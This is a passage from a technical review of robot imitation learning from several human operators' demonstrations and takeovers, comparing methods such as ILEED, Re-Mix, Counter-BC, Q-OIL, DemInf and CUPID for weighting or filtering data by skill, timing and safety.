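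The estimates of expertise look better in chess. From a database of about 10 million games, Beliaev and colleagues took endgames with only kings and pawns and sorted the players into five groups by rating. ILEED had no access to the ratings, but its estimates put the groups in the right order, from 0.921 for the weakest to 0.933 for the strongest, with the top two almost tied.

In both experiments, each person or group had one level of expertise for all situations, because letting it vary did not improve the results. Beliaev and colleagues tested varying expertise only in simulation, with three programs that were each expert at one of three small tasks and acted almost randomly in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70 when expertise could vary and 0.19 with one fixed level per program. The best single program scored 0.44, and ordinary cloning scored 0.10.

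### When ILEED can recover expertise

Even if the noise model is correct, the data may not determine who is an expert. Suppose every operator chooses among three actions with probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 percent. Two explanations fit this equally well. The ideal policy could have those same probabilities, and every operator could follow it perfectly. Or the ideal policy could always choose the first action, and every operator could have an expertise of 0.7, since 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8.

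Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can rule out such false explanations if it knows the correct skill vectors *f(s)* and these vectors tie situations together. Suppose a situation $s_0$ needs a combination of the skills that other situations need, so that $f(s_0)=\sum_j \alpha_j f(s_j)$. An operator's expertise in $s_0$ then follows from their expertise in the other situations. A false explanation would have to divide everyone's expertise in each situation $s_j$ by some constant $C_j$, and still satisfy

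$$\sigma^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\rho_k(s_0)}{C_0}\right)=\sum_j\alpha_j\,\sigma^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\rho_k(s_j)}{C_j}\right)$$

for every operator *k*. If no constants with $C_0\neq 1$ do this, the ideal policy in $s_0$ is the only one that fits. Each additional operator adds an equation but no new constants, so false explanations become less likely with more people.

The proof also assumes that every operator sometimes encounters every situation. Takeover data often violate this assumption, because a cautious operator may never let the pod reach the rim. ILEED would then have to estimate that operator's skill at freeing a jammed pod based only on their corrections in other situations.

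### Errors that most operators share

ILEED measures how closely people agree with a policy it learned from those same people. This works well if bad operators make unrelated mistakes. In one simulated task with obstacles, nine of the ten programs providing demonstrations acted almost at random. ILEED scored 0.91, while ordinary behavior cloning scored 0.18 (and only 0.63 when all ten programs were good). The nine bad programs' actions had little in common, so the one good program determined ILEED's policy.

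Weighting operators by estimated expertise can increase the error when most of them make the same mistake. Suppose five operators line up the coffee pod, and a misleading camera angle makes four of them place it 4 mm too far right. The fifth places it correctly, and everyone's placements scatter by 1 mm. A plain average is 3.2 mm off. The fifth operator is furthest from this average and so gets less weight, which moves the average toward the other four. If we repeat this calculation until it settles, the fifth operator has only about 6 percent of the weight of each of the others, and the policy is 3.9 mm off.

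People with similar training or the same view of the robot could plausibly make the same errors. Most participants in the tunnel study, for example, belonged to groups that often got the direction wrong. ILEED could similarly give less weight to an expert with an unusual but valid method, because it has no information about whether the task succeeded.

ILEED corrects for differences in skill when people's mistakes are independent. It doesn't correct for differences in when people take over, because its model describes which action someone chose but not why they took control at that moment.

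### Confidence for each action

A little outside information can correct a mistaken majority. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, give every recorded action its own weight β(s,a), which they call confidence. Someone also ranks a small share of the runs from best to worst. Each training round then has three steps:

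$$\theta'=\theta-\mu\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{in}}(\theta,\beta)$$

$$\beta_{\mathrm{new}}=\beta-\alpha\nabla_\beta L_{\mathrm{out}}(\theta')$$

$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}}=\theta-\mu\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{in}}(\theta,\beta_{\mathrm{new}})$$

Here μ and α are step sizes. The method makes a trial update to the model using the imitation loss $L_{\mathrm{in}}$ and the current confidence values. It then uses $L_{\mathrm{out}}$ to measure how well the updated model reproduces the known ranking, and shifts confidence toward actions that would have improved the match. It repeats the update with the new confidence values. In the coffee example, a few ranked runs in which off-center pods jammed could be enough to raise confidence in the fifth operator's placements.

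In the experiments, 5 percent of the runs had rankings, or 10 of 200 for a simple reaching task. The method did significantly better than the closest alternative on that task and on a real arm that carried a bottle around an obstacle. On two other simulated tasks, its lead could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.14 and 0.10). All the demonstrations came from partly trained programs or from scripts, so we don't know how well the method handles human mistakes. The method also lets the robot practice during training, which ILEED doesn't need.

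Because confidence applies to single actions, the method can give less weight to an operator's clumsy insertion without reducing the weight of the same operator's good realignment. If the data include non-intervention samples, it could also learn to give less weight to a drift that a permissive operator allowed. This would correct for intervention timing as well as skill, but only if the rankings reflect the harm from drifting. Zhang and colleagues warn that a cautious person may give lower confidence scores than an optimistic one for the same demonstration. Rankings remove that difference in scale, but people may still disagree about the order. For example, a cautious person might rank a slow, careful run above a fast one with a near miss, while a permissive person might prefer the fast run.

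### Weights for data sources

Re-Mix finds a weight for each source of data without using rankings or outcomes. It first trains a reference policy with equal weight per time step. Then it trains a second policy and adjusts the weights at the same time, according to

$$\min_\theta\max_\alpha\sum_k\alpha_k\left[L_k(\theta)-L_k(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

where $L_k$ is the imitation loss on source *k* and the weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1. A source gains weight when the second policy fits it worse than the reference policy does. The average weights from this stage then go into training the final policy.

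Sima and colleagues use an example to show why the reference policy matters. Source A is so noisy that the reference policy and a second policy both have a loss of 0.90, and no policy could do better. On source B, the reference has a loss of 0.50 and the second policy 0.60. A method based only on the highest loss would put all the weight on A, where there is nothing left to learn. Comparing the second policy's loss with the reference's puts the weight on B instead. In their experiments with data from different robots and tasks, leaving out the reference policy lowered average success by 3.8 percentage points, and by 14.3 points on the worst source.

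Hejna and colleagues mostly weight datasets from different robots or scenes, but in one test they treated robomimic's six operators as the sources:

| Operator | Share of time steps | Re-Mix weight |
|---|---|---|
| Better 1 | 9.6% | 22.8% |
| Better 2 | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Okay 1 | 18.7% | 11.9% |
| Okay 2 | 14.4% | 14.6% |
| Worse 1 | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| Worse 2 | 23.7% | 12.7% |

They then used the weights to decide which half of the Square data to keep. The resulting policy succeeded in 77 of 100 attempts, compared with 53 when they kept half of the time steps at random. When they kept only a quarter of the data, the policy succeeded in 59 attempts using the weights and 39 using random selection.

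These are large gains, but part of them may come from no longer overweighting slow operators. Re-Mix raised the two Better operators' combined share from 23 to 43 percent, but weighting every operator equally would have raised it to 33 percent. Hejna and colleagues did not test equal weighting. The weights also aren't a reliable measure of skill, since Worse 1 received more weight than either Okay operator. Guo and colleagues found that the first Worse operator's demonstrations were much less useful than the second's. If both papers number the operators the same way, Re-Mix cut the more useful operator's weight by nearly half and the less useful one's by only a tenth.

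Unusual data can also gain weight for the wrong reason. In an early test, a source of purely random actions received 94 percent of the weight. Its share fell to 16 percent after the researchers rescaled the actions to give both sources similar distributions.

Re-Mix might partly correct for intervention timing under HG-DAgger, where timing mainly affects which situations the data cover. It should give permissive operators more weight if they contribute a few difficult recoveries that the policy hasn't yet learned. Nobody seems to have tried this with takeovers.

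### Choosing among nearby actions

Another option is to trust every correction a bit less, without ranking anyone. Sagheb and Losey, in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, assume that people usually intend a good action and perform something close to it. Their method, Counter-BC, lets the policy choose any action within a distance Δ of the recorded one. For each recorded action, the loss simplifies to

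$$H(\bar\pi)-\ln\sum_{a'\in C(s,a)}\pi_\theta(a'|s)$$

where $C(s,a)$ is the set of nearby actions and $\bar\pi$ is the policy restricted to that set. The logarithm penalizes the policy for choosing actions outside the set. The entropy $H$ penalizes it for spreading its choices within the set, so the policy learns to commit to one action.

Suppose one operator moves the drifting pod 4 mm left and another moves it 2 mm left. With Δ = 1.5 mm, every movement between 2.5 and 3.5 mm is acceptable for both recordings. The policy can learn whichever of these best matches its movements in similar situations. Ordinary cloning with the same kind of policy would also center on about 3 mm, but it would learn to vary its movements as much as the two operators did.

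Sagheb and Losey tested this on pooled data from 20 people, who each spent two minutes steering a robot arm to play air hockey. Policies trained with Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than those trained with ordinary cloning or two other methods for imperfect data. On robomimic's Can task, using data from all six operators, Counter-BC improved on ordinary cloning by 21 percent and on a policy with memory by 15 percent. One of the competing methods was ILEED without operator labels, so the experiments don't show whether Counter-BC is better than ILEED with labels.

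An engineer still has to choose Δ, with larger values for less skilled operators. If Δ is too large, the policy loses necessary detail and can do worse than ordinary cloning. Counter-BC also can't fix an error that operators share if the error is larger than Δ. With a Δ of 1.5 mm, for example, it couldn't fix the misplaced pod in the earlier example.

The method is meant for small differences in skill, not for different routes. If some people pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, Sagheb and Losey expect the policy to pick one side, which would be fine if it always picked the same side. But the policy might also aim between the two routes and hit the obstacle, because it has a single most likely action and the logarithm heavily penalizes ignoring either group.

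Differences in timing cause a similar problem when the data include the robot's own actions. If an operator moves the pod 4 mm left and the robot, on another shift, lets it slide 1 mm right, a Δ of 2.5 mm makes a 1.5 mm movement to the left acceptable for both. The method would treat a disagreement about whether to intervene as if it were imprecise movement.

### Using corrections to guide exploration

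Q-OIL, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Teegavarapu and colleagues developed after their study of human takeovers, uses corrections as suggestions for the robot to try. It rewards the robot for completing the task and adds a small bonus *b* for every human action, such as 0.025 when success is worth 1.

Adding this bonus to the reward and training one critic on the total would teach the robot to make mistakes that bring a human to help. A critic is a network that estimates how well things will go after an action, so it also gives credit to the actions that came before a reward. If the pod drifts and an operator takes over for 10 steps, the bonuses from the takeover would add about 0.24 to the estimated value of the last drifting action, assuming a discount factor of 0.99.

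Q-OIL therefore trains two critics. The task critic $Q_{\mathrm{TD}}$ learns only from the task reward, and the optimistic critic $Q_{\mathrm{Opt}}$ adds the bonus for the current action but uses the task critic for everything that follows. Their training targets are

$$Q_{\mathrm{TD}}:\; r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q_{\mathrm{TD}}(s',a')]$$

$$Q_{\mathrm{Opt}}:\; r+b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{human}]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q_{\mathrm{TD}}(s',a')]$$

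where $s'$ is the next situation. Human actions therefore gain 0.025, while the drift that led to the takeover gains nothing directly. The policy learns to choose actions that the optimistic critic rates highly, and a small extra term encourages it to imitate corrections. If a correction is much worse than the robot's alternative, the task reward outweighs the bonus. One step from success, for example, a delay of three steps costs about 0.03. In simulations with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, success stayed stable with two critics but fell as the bonus grew with one.

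Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise two simulated tasks with each of six methods, including a version of Q-OIL without the imitation term. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed fewer takeovers than the other methods. HG-DAgger learned some useful behavior but relied too heavily on flawed corrections, and RLIF failed to learn in the time available.

On real robots, one person supervised each method. Starting from a pretrained policy, Q-OIL learned to put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket and succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts, while a method that combined reinforcement learning with imitation of corrections never completed the task. Q-OIL needed 17 takeovers during training, compared with 36 for the other method. When pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and the other method in 3 of 10, but with so few attempts this difference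 could easily be chance.

Another simulation varied the quality of the corrections. The weakest simulated supervisor succeeded 42 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the task, and the best always succeeded. HG-DAgger was competitive when the corrections were perfect. Q-OIL's lead grew as the corrections got worse, which is good evidence that it can work with low-skill supervisors. But when the researchers changed the rule for when the simulated supervisor took over, the ranking of the other methods changed, so results from one takeover style may not hold for another.

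None of these policies learned from several people's corrections at once. With pooled data, Q-OIL should be able to correct for some differences in timing as well as skill, because the task critic also learns from the moments when nobody took over. The critic would learn from the permissive operator's shifts which drifts end in a jam. However, the robot needs a reliable signal of success and enough practice to learn from it.

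### Moments without a takeover

When a method learns only from recorded actions, giving more weight to the cautious operator's corrections does not explain why the permissive operator left the robot alone. A weight based on how well the permissive operator steers does not measure how much their inaction should count.

Suppose half of all drifts are harmful. The cautious operator takes over in 90 percent of the harmful ones and 20 percent of the harmless ones, while the permissive operator takes over in 30 and 5 percent. The chance that a drift is harmless then rises from 50 to 89 percent when the cautious operator doesn't take over, but only to 58 percent when the permissive operator doesn't. An uncorrected action is therefore much safer to imitate in the cautious operator's data, even when the robot does the same thing in both recordings.

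An engineer could therefore weight each operator's corrections by skill and their non-intervention samples by how reliably they stop harmful behavior. In this example, the cautious operator's non-intervention samples would deserve more weight even if the permissive operator were better at lining up the pod.

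## Filtering out operators or their corrections

Filtering is the extreme case of weighting, in which some data get a weight of zero. It is simpler than choosing a weight for each operator and works with any training method. But if only one operator ever corrected the robot in some situation, filtering out those corrections leaves the policy with none to learn from there, whereas it can still learn from them if they have a low weight.

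An engineer can delete all of an operator's data, single episodes, or segments such as one takeover. Suppose two skilled, cautious operators always realign the coffee pod in the air, while a third, who is permissive and clumsy, is the only one who ever frees a pod jammed against the rim. Suppose also that a policy trained only on the skilled operators' data jams the pod in 10 percent of runs and never frees it, so it succeeds 90 percent of the time. With the third operator's data added, the policy aligns the pod less well and jams it in 14 percent of runs, but it frees 60 percent of the jams and so succeeds 94.4 percent of the time. Removing the third operator's data would therefore make the policy worse. Keeping only that operator's good recoveries from the rim could be better still. If the policy jammed the pod in 10 percent of runs and still freed 60 percent of the jams, it would succeed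 96 percent of the time. Deleting whole episodes is less precise, because an episode with a good recovery may also contain the bad alignment that made it necessary.

HG-DAgger already filters by segment, since it deletes all the robot's own actions. *I3L* labels every frame as demonstration, takeover, the 15 frames before a takeover, or autonomous operation, and compares several ways of using these classes. HG-DAgger's rule worked best, but it can still let some robot actions through. The *I3L* policy predicts chunks of actions, and the filter checks only where a chunk starts, so a chunk that begins late in a takeover can include robot actions from after the hand-back. If a takeover is shorter than a chunk, every target chunk that starts in it includes some robot actions.

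### Does another operator's data fit?

Gandhi and colleagues measured how much a second person's demonstrations help or hurt. For each of three simulated tasks, they trained a base policy on one proficient operator's demonstrations, added demonstrations from another operator and retrained. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs, with and without a filter on the added data:

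| Added data | Square nut, all | Square nut, filtered | Round nut, all | Round nut, filtered | Hammer, all | Hammer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | – | 13.3 | – | 24.7 | – |
| Operator 1 | 54.3 | 61.0 | 26.7 | 32.0 | 38.0 | 39.7 |
| Operator 2 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 22.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 32.7 |
| Operator 3 | 37.3 | 42.7 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Operator 4 | 27.3 | 37.3 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

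On the hammer task, adding five demonstrations to the original 25 cut success from 24.7 to 4 percent. According to the paper, Operator 1 on the two nut tasks had also recorded the base set, so the large gains there come from more data in the same style.

The filter uses a compatibility measure that combines agreement with the base policy and novelty:

$$M(s,a)=\begin{cases}1-\min\left(\dfrac{(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(s)-a)^2}{\lambda},\,1\right) & \text{if novelty}(s)<\eta\\[4pt] 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

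The base policy is an ensemble of five networks, and novelty is the standard deviation of their predictions. In a familiar situation, an action scores lower the more it differs from the base policy's action. On the square nut task, where λ is 0.4, a squared difference of 0.1 gives a score of 0.75, and 0.4 or more gives 0. In an unfamiliar situation, every action scores 1 because any new data could help there. Setting λ and η requires examples of demonstrations already known to be compatible and incompatible.

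Filtering improved ten of the twelve results, though many of the gains are small compared with the variation between training runs. The clearest gain was for Operator 4 on the square nut, but it only brought success back to about the base policy's level. On the hammer task, policies trained on filtered data from Operators 3 and 4 still performed far below the base policy, although Gandhi and colleagues write that filtered data are at least as good as the base policy.

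Nobody seems to have tried this filter on takeovers, and it would probably wrongly delete the cautious operator's corrections and keep the permissive operator's. If all five networks predict lowering the drifting pod, the situation counts as familiar, and the cautious operator's correction to the left gets a low score because it differs from that mistake. The permissive operator's rescue at the rim starts in an unfamiliar situation, so it scores 1 however clumsy it is.

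### Guiding people while they record

Gandhi and colleagues also used the measure to guide people during collection. Participants first watched five examples of the base operator's style. As they recorded, an indicator turned green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. The system rejected a demonstration if the number of actions scoring 0 exceeded 5 percent of its length, then replayed the three worst segments along with a similar demonstration from the base operator. The average success rates, in percent, were:

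| Task | Base policy | Unguided | Unguided, then filtered | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut | 13.3 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 15.7 |
| Hammer | 24.7 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 31.8 |
| Real robot, sliding an egg onto a plate | 60 | 30 | – | 85 |

Guidance helped much more than filtering, which can only remove awkward demonstrations. The round nut study compared two groups of eight people, and a *t*-test on their individual results gives a *p*-value of about 0.03. The other two studies had four people each, who always recorded without guidance first, so part of their improvement could come from practice.

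A small follow-up used takeovers instead of full demonstrations on the round nut task. (The appendix mentions three participants but lists results for four.) Guidance helped three of the four but hurt the fourth so much that the average was 25.7 percent with or without it. More importantly for pooling, all four people's unguided corrections improved on the base policy's 13.3 percent, while unguided demonstrations had made it worse. Gandhi and colleagues explain that the robot needed help only at a few critical moments, such as picking up the nut. That also leaves fewer places where a second person's style can conflict with the first person's. But each policy combined the base demonstrations with only one person's corrections, so corrections from several people could still conflict.

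Datta and colleagues object that this kind of guidance keeps the robot from learning other valid methods. They also object that it relies on people following suggestions, which tired or stubborn supervisors may not do. Gandhi and colleagues concede the first point. Their method treats the base operator's preferences as correct, so if that person pours the cereal before the milk, the system steers everyone else to do the same.

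The alternative is a policy that can represent several methods, like the energy-based one that Datta and colleagues trained on clockwise and counterclockwise pushes. This isn't always enough when data are scarce. Gandhi and colleagues tried a policy that could output two actions, one for each operator, and adding Operator 4's data still lowered its success on all three tasks. Guiding operators toward one method therefore seems reasonable when the dataset is small and the choice of method doesn't matter for the task. It becomes a problem if the chosen method later stops working.

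The second objection is probably more serious for takeovers than for demonstrations. The interface enforced compliance by making people repeat rejected demonstrations, and participants found it only slightly more demanding. An operator who has just saved a real robot from a collision can't repeat the takeover, and shouldn't be watching a colored indicator during it. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) proposes plain-language feedback after each episode. This feedback was designed for demonstrations, but it would suit takeovers better than the indicator.

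### Scoring data by predictability

DemInf, which Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, propose, doesn't need a base operator. It scores demonstrations by the mutual information between situations *S* and actions *A*:

$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S)$$

The entropy $H(A)$ is high when the data contain many different actions, and $H(A\mid S)$ is low when the situation makes the action predictable. If an operator moves left and right equally often and the situation always determines the direction, the mutual information is 1 bit. It is 0 if the operator picks a direction at random or always moves left. DemInf compresses each situation and each action into a few numbers, estimates every moment's contribution from its nearest neighbors in the data, and averages these contributions over the demonstration.

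The researchers checked the scores against robomimic's operator labels. With camera images as input, DemInf identified the better operators' demonstrations more reliably than the other methods tested. Training on the selected data raised success on Can by over 10 percent compared with using everything, and DemInf was the only method that helped on Square. In tests on a real arm, half of the demonstrations contained deliberate mistakes, which are probably easier to detect than ordinary clumsiness. Policies trained on the half DemInf selected beat those trained on a random half, but training on all the data worked slightly better than filtering for putting a pen in a cup.

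Hejna and colleagues advise against deleting individual moments by score. Scores were lowest during the grasp, because it is hard to predict exactly when the gripper will close, so this kind of filtering could remove the part of the task that matters most.

Takeovers could cause the same problem for whole episodes. If the recordings include the robot's own actions, those come from a policy and are usually easy to predict from the situation, while the human's sudden change of direction is not. Ranking episodes by mutual information would then tend to favor those with few takeovers, and therefore the permissive operator's episodes. Hejna and colleagues also warn that long pauses score well, and these would include the time a permissive operator leaves a stalled robot alone. A handful of recoveries from a rare jam would have unreliable scores because they have few close neighbors. These are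 inferences, because DemInf's tests used only full demonstrations.

### Scoring data by its effect on success

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how much each demonstration contributed to the robot's successes and failures. They train a policy, let it attempt the task on its own, and score demonstration ξ as

$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

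Here τ is a test run of *H* steps, and $R(\tau)$ is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The term ψ estimates how much more likely the robot's action $a'$ would become if the recorded action *a* had slightly more weight in training. A demonstration therefore scores well if it made the robot's actions in successful runs more likely, and badly if it did the same for actions in failed runs.

One of their experiments is direct evidence that filtering for consistency can remove a valid method. A real robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle, either by sliding it or by first picking it up and moving it. Two thirds of the demonstrations used sliding. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable in a way the robot couldn't see. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. Policies trained on CUPID's selections picked it up more often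 and succeeded 84 to 88 percent of the time. DemInf had rated the pick-up demonstrations worse because they varied more, and the policy trained on its selections kept sliding the bin.

On robomimic, DemInf kept the demonstrations with the best operator labels, but policies trained on CUPID's selections did as well or better. How much filtering helps depends on the task. About 15 percent of the data was enough for lifting a cube, while on Square removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. Hejna and colleagues may have seen a gain on Square because their policy was simpler than the diffusion policy Agia and colleagues used.

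*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that trains a classifier to distinguish successful from failed runs and uses it to filter demonstrations. The method raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points, but it couldn't work on the recycling bin because there were no successful runs to learn from.

Success is a better standard than consistency, but it handles rare events poorly. Agia and colleagues used 25 test runs on real robots. If the pod jams in 2 percent of runs, there is a 60 percent chance that 25 runs contain no jam. The only recoveries from a jam would then seem to contribute nothing, and the filter might delete them. A shortcut that knocks over a glass once in 50 runs would likewise have a 60 percent chance of causing no accident in 25 runs. A filter based on success may therefore favor a permissive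 operator who tolerates near misses, especially if there is a time limit and the shortcut is faster.

### Smoothness and speed

Cheaper scores look only at the movement itself. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, argue that skilled people move smoothly, and propose two scores. Spectral arc length (SAL) breaks the speed of the robot's hand into frequencies and measures the length of the resulting curve:

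$$\mathrm{SAL}=-\sum_k\sqrt{(f_k-f_{k-1})^2+(L_k-L_{k-1})^2}$$

where $L_k$ is the logarithm of the strength at frequency $f_k$. Jittery movement gives a long, jagged curve and a more negative score. Trajectory-envelope distance (TED) measures how far a path strays from a smoothed copy of itself. It smooths the stretches between gripper contacts separately, so that it doesn't penalize the grasp itself.

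On a difficult two-armed robomimic task, a policy trained on the 50 demonstrations ranked best by SAL succeeded 55 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for a policy trained on all 300. On a block-pushing task with a real arm, training on the 100 demonstrations ranked best by TED, out of 200, gave 88 percent success, compared with 68 percent for the full set and 59 percent for random halves. Neither score helped on Square with all six operators' data.

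*Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) found that SAL mostly measures how long a demonstration takes. On Can, SAL ranks a random Better demonstration above a random Worse one 95.2 percent of the time, but choosing the shorter of the two picks the Better one 95.7 percent of the time. Among demonstrations of similar length, SAL's figure drops to 62.8 percent, which could be due to chance.

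Bassi also tested the scores on 3,900 machine-generated attempts at Can, most of them failures. A behavior-cloning policy trained on the half that TED ranked higher succeeded 24 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for a random half. In failed attempts, the robot often hovered near one spot, a motion that a smooth curve fits well, while in successful ones it made large movements to reach and grasp the can. This is a somewhat unfair test of TED, because Kulkarni and colleagues intended TED only for successful demonstrations and Bassi had to reimplement it from the paper. The results also depended on the policy. Selecting for low jerk, meaning gradual changes in acceleration, made no clear difference to behavior cloning but raised a diffusion policy's success from about 12 to 21 percent.

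The closest thing to a test on takeovers is an artificial example in the same paper. Bassi generated a pick-and-place movement, a copy at half speed, and a copy with a correction before the grasp, in which the hand lifts, shifts sideways and comes down again, almost exactly as an operator would realign the coffee pod. The version with the correction scored worst on both TED and jerk, and the slow copy scored best on TED. A real emergency correction, such as pulling the arm away from someone's hand, would be more abrupt and probably score even worse. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that TED may penalize abrupt movements that a task needs.

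The closest evidence suggests that scoring takeovers differently from the rest of an episode may not help. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) compared three strategies on three tasks. Scoring each phase separately was never the best strategy, and it was the worst on two tasks.

Filtering by speed can introduce its own bias. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) measures takeover quality by the number of steps per successful episode, which averaged 99 for a skilled operator and 125 for an unskilled one. This measure is sensible if both operators take over at similar moments. Otherwise, a permissive operator's episodes may be longer because jams take time to clear, and a speed filter would remove good rescues along with clumsy ones. It would also penalize a cautious operator who slows the arm near a person.

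### A safety standard independent of the majority

None of these scores measures how close the robot came to causing harm. Suppose three operators let the arm pass 2 cm from a glass jug, while a fourth takes over and keeps it 6 cm away. A filter based on agreement between operators would tend to delete the fourth operator's corrections as outliers. If the company then hired four more operators as cautious as the fourth, the same filter would start deleting the 2 cm passes, even though the jug and the arm were the same.

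A safety filter therefore needs a limit based on the robot and the task. If the arm needs 3 cm to stop at its normal speed, an engineer might require 4 cm of clearance. The three permissive operators' passes would then fail, no matter how many people work that way. The barrier function in Sun and colleagues' racing experiment uses a fixed minimum distance of this kind, whereas HG-DAgger's learned safety threshold depends on when operators choose to take over.

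The limit should apply only to movements that bring the robot into danger. If it also applied to movements that get the robot out, the filter would delete late rescues, as the racing filter might. The filter could keep any step with at least 4 cm of clearance, plus any closer step that increases the clearance without moving too fast or pressing too hard. It would then delete the permissive operator's approach to the jug but keep the retreat. Before training, the engineer should also count the remaining recoveries from each kind of failure. If the filter has removed every example of freeing a jammed pod, a skilled operator can record new ones with a deliberately jammed pod.
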